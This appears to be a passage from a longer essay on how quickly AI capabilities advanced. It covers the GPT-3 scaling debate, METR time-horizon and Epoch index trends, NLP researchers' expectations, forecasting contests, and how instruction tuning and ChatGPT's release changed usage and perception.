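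They also differed, less openly, over spending. GPT-3's loss was close to what OpenAI's scaling law predicted for its compute, so it did not break that trend. It did arrive earlier than the trend over time suggested, because OpenAI decided to pay for a much larger model before others did. Christiano could fairly say that the technology behaved as expected, but anyone outside OpenAI had to guess when someone would spend the money. A jump in spending is therefore a real break for people trying to prepare, even if engineers learn nothing new from it about how models learn.

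Gwern has the stronger argument on whether anyone predicted the specific new abilities. Gwern asked for a forecast from 2018 that GPT-2's behaviour would appear at about 1.5 billion parameters and few-shot learning at roughly ten times that size. The commenter defending the trend had none. OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that task scores would rise with more compute and data, and had invested money on that basis, but it was predicting only general improvement. The commenter fairly replied that Christiano's side had not predicted that GPT-3's abilities were impossible either. Since Christiano's side made no forecast about those abilities, their appearance is not evidence for or against its method.

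### Task lengths since 2019

Since the debate, researchers have built measures that are closer to practical ability than perplexity is. The best known is the time horizon that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They timed people with relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how often each model succeeded. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

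*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, meaning the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon would usually complete a ten-minute task and fail at one that takes a day.

METR estimated early on that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At the old rate, one hour would have become about seven hours in the 20 months since. Getting from one hour to 27 takes 4.8 doublings, or 33 months at the old rate, so models are about 13 months ahead of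 the earlier trend. This figure is rough because the tasks changed.

The curve bent upwards over a series of models, whereas the lead on Penn Treebank came largely from a single model, GPT-3. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

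Forecasting was not easy even with a trend to extrapolate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a prediction of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, which started from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and allowed for a possible speed-up. It concludes that the prediction was too low, because Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is quite close to the prediction, though it was measured on harder tasks.

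The evidence is weakest for long tasks. The test set that METR (2026) expanded to 228 tasks in January included 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The upper end of the likely range for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for errors in METR's figures for how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in those figures could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and the public data don't show whether it did.

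*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found another problem with the scale by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI models hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could make progress look faster than it was while models passed through that range. It cannot explain the growth since March 2025, because the best horizon was already about an hour by then.

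### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids relying on one set of tasks. It combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Models that took several of the tests link them together, so when an old benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can continue the series.

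*METR Time Horizons* reports that the index's growth rate also roughly doubled in early 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which found that Anthropic's progress on the index had again become about twice as fast since October 2025. METR puts the overall speed-up in capabilities at between 1.3-fold and threefold. As with time horizons, the trend became steeper without a single large jump.

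But the index has no natural unit. A model with a higher score is probably better, but ten points near the bottom of the scale may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points near the top. A doubling of the index's growth rate therefore has a less definite meaning than a doubling of training compute or revenue. The index also shares the limits of its benchmarks, which mostly consist of tasks whose answers are easy to mark.

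Work inside companies is often messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used the index to estimate METR-style horizons for recent models and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

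## What researchers expected and what ChatGPT changed

GPT-3 was at most about five years ahead of the earlier trend on the standard tests. Yet many specialists remember GPT-3 or ChatGPT as a shock, and ChatGPT was the first large language model that much of the public had used. How sudden the rise felt seems to have depended on what people expected and when they first tried a large model.

### Reactions to the transformer, BERT and GPT-3

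In April 2025 Quanta Magazine published interviews with 19 people who had worked in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. They were recalling events from up to eight years earlier and knew the outcome, so their accounts are better evidence of what surprised them than of what they would have predicted at the time.

The transformer made little impression on several researchers in 2017. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University heard Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, present it at a Google workshop. He stressed that the design owed little to any insight into language, and most of the audience concluded that it was a collection of hacks. R. Thomas McCoy's research team discussed looking into transformers that summer but decided they were a passing fad. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin was also unimpressed, though his student Nazneen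 Rajani thought the transformer paper looked like a turning point. Mooney still considers the transformer the wrong model of how to process language, but he says he did not realise what it could do after training on a lot of data.

In late 2018, BERT led many researchers to drop their projects. Scores on the standard tests rose faster than they expected, and they called for harder tests. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked submissions to a public leaderboard and noticed that more and more were old or simple ideas on a larger scale. He recalls that colleagues assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, saw the same pattern and found it uninteresting. Before GPT-3, then, the field already had evidence that scale worked, but researchers could also take the rising scores as a sign that the tests were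 too easy.

GPT-3 mainly shocked people who had access to it. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, who got early access, tried it on the tasks from his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that the model had only memorised its impressive answers. He repeatedly tried to make it fail on logic questions, but had to admit that it was more than a trick. Yejin Choi judged GPT-3's everyday knowledge to be about two-thirds good, whereas GPT-2's had been close to useless.

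Some researchers did not want to study GPT-3. OpenAI did not release its code and instead offered the model through an API, which let customers' programs send text to the model on the company's computers. Bowman recalls that NLP researchers disapproved for a while of studies mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private, paid product. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen gave up on building another benchmark because testing GPT-3 seemed to her like testing a company's product for free. These objections had some merit, since outsiders could not check how OpenAI had trained the model, but they also discouraged academics from examining the strongest system available.

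Much of the argument in those years was about whether language models understand anything. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that learns to imitate the messages people send each other but has no idea what life on land is like. They argued that a model trained only on the form of language is in the same position. Some researchers found the dispute so unpleasant that they left Twitter. The debate did little to prepare either side for what came next, because a researcher's view of the octopus argument didn't determine how useful they expected larger models to become.

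### A survey from before ChatGPT

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so hindsight cannot have affected the answers. Of the 480 respondents, the analysis covered the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years for venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Those 327 were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. For each statement, respondents said whether they agreed and guessed how many others would.

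| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| NLP researchers should use more insights from other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

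The first row shows the largest gap in the survey, with respondents estimating that nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling when only about one in six did. Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, would be necessary for some important problems. 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science.

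A researcher could reject the statement on scaling and still expect something like ChatGPT within months, because the statement covers every important problem in the field and allows for any amount of data and compute that could exist this century. The 83% who rejected it therefore did not necessarily expect progress to stall. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, and 73% thought automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The results show that most respondents wanted the field to put less effort into scale, but not that they thought scale would fail. Michael and colleagues did not ask what models would be able to do by the end of 2022.

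The sample also overrepresented people in the United States, who made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members. Twitter was the most common way respondents had heard about the survey. Only 22% worked in industry, where most of the largest models came from. Bowman, who helped run the survey, told Quanta Magazine that the industry researchers behind the early work on scaling had never been close to academic NLP, and that the two groups did not talk much. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, took the survey at his first big conference, a few months before ChatGPT came out. He remembers dismissing people who thought scaling would lead to general intelligence.

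### Why scaling had low standing

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why a method that worked attracted so little academic enthusiasm. It draws on interviews with 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, researchers apply the new method to one task after another. Gururaja and colleagues call this the exploit phase. Once the easy gains are gone, researchers enter the explore phase, in which they examine the method's flaws and try alternatives until someone finds the next breakthrough.

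Most interviewees gave exploit work little respect because it is easy and likely to succeed. There was a lot of it after BERT. In 2021, 46.7% of all ACL papers cited the BERT paper. Only two other papers, the transformer paper and one on word vectors, had ever been cited by more than 20% of ACL papers in a single year.

The interviewees disagreed about whether scaling counts as exploit work. Some thought it did, because they saw it as a reliable way to turn more resources into more capability. A minority argued that recent models had shown surprising new abilities, and some thought that colleagues underestimated the engineering involved. The predictability that the first group complained about is also a good explanation of why companies invested. A predictable return on more compute is dull for a researcher who needs a new idea to publish, but very attractive to a company that wants a better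 product.

The interviewees were mostly at North American institutions, and all had at least three publications in the field. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during the interviews, so the interviewees' views of scaling were not independent of the events they were explaining.

### Early bets on scale

A few people had published arguments for scale before GPT-3. In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) described a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision in *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first but then stopped helping, and simpler methods that used far more computation eventually overtook those programs. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the available computation were fixed, although far more becomes available in only slightly more time than a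 typical research project takes.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had made a similar point about language in a 2018 lecture. He said that systems worked much better when they learned linguistic knowledge themselves than when people built it in, according to a book excerpt in Fortune (2026). Four years later, half of the survey's respondents believed almost the opposite.

Sutton was right about the direction, but his essay is hard to judge as a forecast because it gives no date, model size or task. It also doesn't discuss GPT-2 or transformers. He chose his four examples after the fact, so they can't show how often relying on more computation fails.

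OpenAI's researchers took a larger risk by spending money on the idea. In summer 2019, co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that with enough compute and data a neural network "will do amazing things". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recalled that the team behind OpenAI's game-playing system kept expecting progress to stall, but it never did. Both remarks are vague, but the scaling laws OpenAI published in January 2020 were much more specific, and GPT-3's performance then followed them closely.

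Both quotations come from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's 2020 essay responding to GPT-3. The hypothesis is that a simple network will develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour if developers keep enlarging it and training it on varied data, because such behaviour is eventually the easiest way to reduce its prediction errors.

One of Gwern's examples shows why important improvements in a model may barely reduce its loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random does one bit worse on the pronoun than a model that always gets it right. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead matters even more rarely, so it affects the average even less. According to this argument, a model that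 has already learned spelling and grammar can improve much further only by learning such things, and the last small reductions in loss require the most understanding.

Gwern admits finding this argument unconvincing before the results came in. Learning the rarer facts might have required more text than exists, or a network many times larger than anyone could build. Gwern had also expected GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters, and thought the models of 2019 and early 2020 showed that the gains were beginning to shrink.

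Gwern was right about the technology, but the predictions about companies were mixed. Gwern wrote that Google's laboratories had the hardware, money and staff to match GPT-3 but lacked the conviction. This looked right for a while, since five months after GPT-3 nobody else had published an ordinary model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG. But Gwern also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and by mid-2022 several companies had trained larger models.

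These early advocates deserve some credit because they publicly disagreed with most of their colleagues, and OpenAI acted on its view before anyone knew the result. But it is easy to give them too much, because people remember the confident predictions that came true.

### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasting contests are fairer evidence, because the forecasters commit to numbers in advance. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest with prizes for predicting the best scores on four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that require a written answer, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Chinchilla had done so well. Steinhardt (2022) reports the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

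| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters gave probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of those distributions.

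The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published the record result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic. The MMLU error did not depend on that day, because Chinchilla had already reached about the same score that spring.

The contest's website also limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may have made some of the distributions too narrow. But Steinhardt had paid another forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate prediction without that limit, and Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

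Steinhardt thinks the typical machine learning researcher would have made even worse predictions than the forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected models to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. When his group first released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. This evidence is anecdotal, since he had no forecasts from typical researchers to check.

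A year later, expertise seemed more useful. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell comfortably within his expected range. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) also compares forecasts for 2024 that AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events in general) had made in a 2022 tournament. The experts' forecasts looked better, although Steinhardt had to judge them against newer forecasts because 2024 had not yet arrived. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Some of the experts may simply have known about Minerva by then.

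Most people still underestimated AI progress after ChatGPT. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

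Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also thought about scores in the wrong way. Early in a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so models can look nearly hopeless on a test shortly before they do well on it. Some forecasts were too low, but Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

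People can be repeatedly surprised by a trend they could have looked up. Their surprise in 2020 and 2022 is good evidence that their expectations were poor, but weak evidence that the technology had suddenly changed.

### Training models to follow instructions

Users of the original GPT-3 had to write a request as the beginning of a document. A model trained only to predict text may follow "How do I descale a kettle?" with another question, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Including worked examples in the input usually solves this, but most people would not think to do so.

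OpenAI changed GPT-3's behaviour by training it further on human judgements, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People write good answers to a variety of requests, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on them.
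2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A common way to connect scores with rankings in the second step is

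*P*(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Here *r* is the score the reward model gives an answer. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the rankings as closely as possible. The trained reward model can then score far more answers than people have time to read.

OpenAI asked raters to compare models' answers to requests from its customers. The raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the full GPT-3, which had 135 times as many parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons, and in 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A good prompt could therefore provide part of the benefit of training on human feedback, but the training also helped users who did not know how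 to write one.

People were judging how well an answer fitted the request, so their preference for the small model does not mean that it was more capable in general. The smaller versions of GPT-3 had failed at nearly all three-digit additions, and learning which answers people like is unlikely to change that. But on ordinary requests, a limited model that attempts the task can beat a stronger one that misreads it. A model can therefore become much more useful without getting better at predicting web text, and a chart of prediction loss would not show the improvement.

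### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) describes the chatbot as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by a similar method on conversations. Trainers chatted with the model, OpenAI picked one of its messages at random and generated several alternatives, and the trainers ranked them. OpenAI repeated this process several times. The chat format also made the system easier to use, because a user who got a poor answer could say what was wrong in the next message instead of writing a better prompt from scratch.

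Little of the technology behind ChatGPT was new in November 2022. The underlying GPT-3.5 model was most of a year old. Two days before the launch, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. It was better than its predecessors at handling complex instructions and writing longer texts. ChatGPT differed from it mainly in that it was trained for conversation and available on a free web page. OpenAI called the launch a research preview and said it wanted users' feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses.

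ChatGPT had over a million users less than a week after its release, according to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022).

Specialists felt the effects almost as quickly. Researchers told Quanta Magazine that at a major conference a week after the launch, people asked whether it would be their field's last. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. McCoy says that a rival's paper often makes a single project pointless, but ChatGPT did this to whole types of research. Rajani's manager at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told her that the company had dismissed part of the research team and that the rest would now either pretrain models or train them to follow instructions.

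Callison-Burch had not predicted ChatGPT either, but he says he was prepared for it because he had gone through the same experience with GPT-3 in 2020. Colleagues who had never used GPT-3, or had dismissed it, saw two years of progress all at once when ChatGPT was released.

Public attention changed even more. Before ChatGPT, Pavlick had spoken to a journalist once or twice at most, and afterwards she appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes*. Bender counted only five working days without a media enquiry between January and June. At Princeton, a student showed the linguist Christiane Fellbaum a paper with her name on it and asked her about it. She leafed through it and thought it looked like her own work, until he told her ChatGPT had written it.

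### How use can jump when the model barely changes

Several small obstacles can together keep nearly everyone from using a new tool. As an invented example, suppose a million people would find a model's answers useful, but only one in 50 is willing to set up a paid developer account, and only one in ten of those can write a prompt that works. That leaves 2,000 users. A free page that accepts ordinary requests removes both obstacles and raises the number of potential users 500-fold, even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Obstacles multiply in this way whenever a user has to get past all of them.

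Word of mouth can make the jump steeper. If each new user persuades an average of 0.8 other people to try the system, 1,000 initial users lead to a total of 5,000, and then growth stops. If each persuades 1.2, every round of new users is 20% larger than the last, and growth continues until most interested people have heard of the system. A modest change in how easy a system is to share can therefore decide whether it stays a curiosity or spreads widely. Dugan remembers that GPT-3 amazed everyone he showed it to, but he had to show it to them on his laptop. With ChatGPT, anyone who saw an amusing answer could open the same page and try it.

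The web page probably explains only part of ChatGPT's popularity. Between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI also improved the underlying model, trained it on human feedback and then made it free to use, and nobody tested these changes separately. The closest comparison is text-davinci-003, but it came out only two days before ChatGPT, which is too short a time to tell how popular it would have become on its own.

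Putting the original GPT-3 on a free web page in 2020 would also have gone badly. Rajani recalls that it would say no when people asked questions such as whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to reject inappropriate requests, and although this did not always work, it made a public release much less risky. Human feedback therefore made the model easier for beginners to use and gave OpenAI more reason to give them access.
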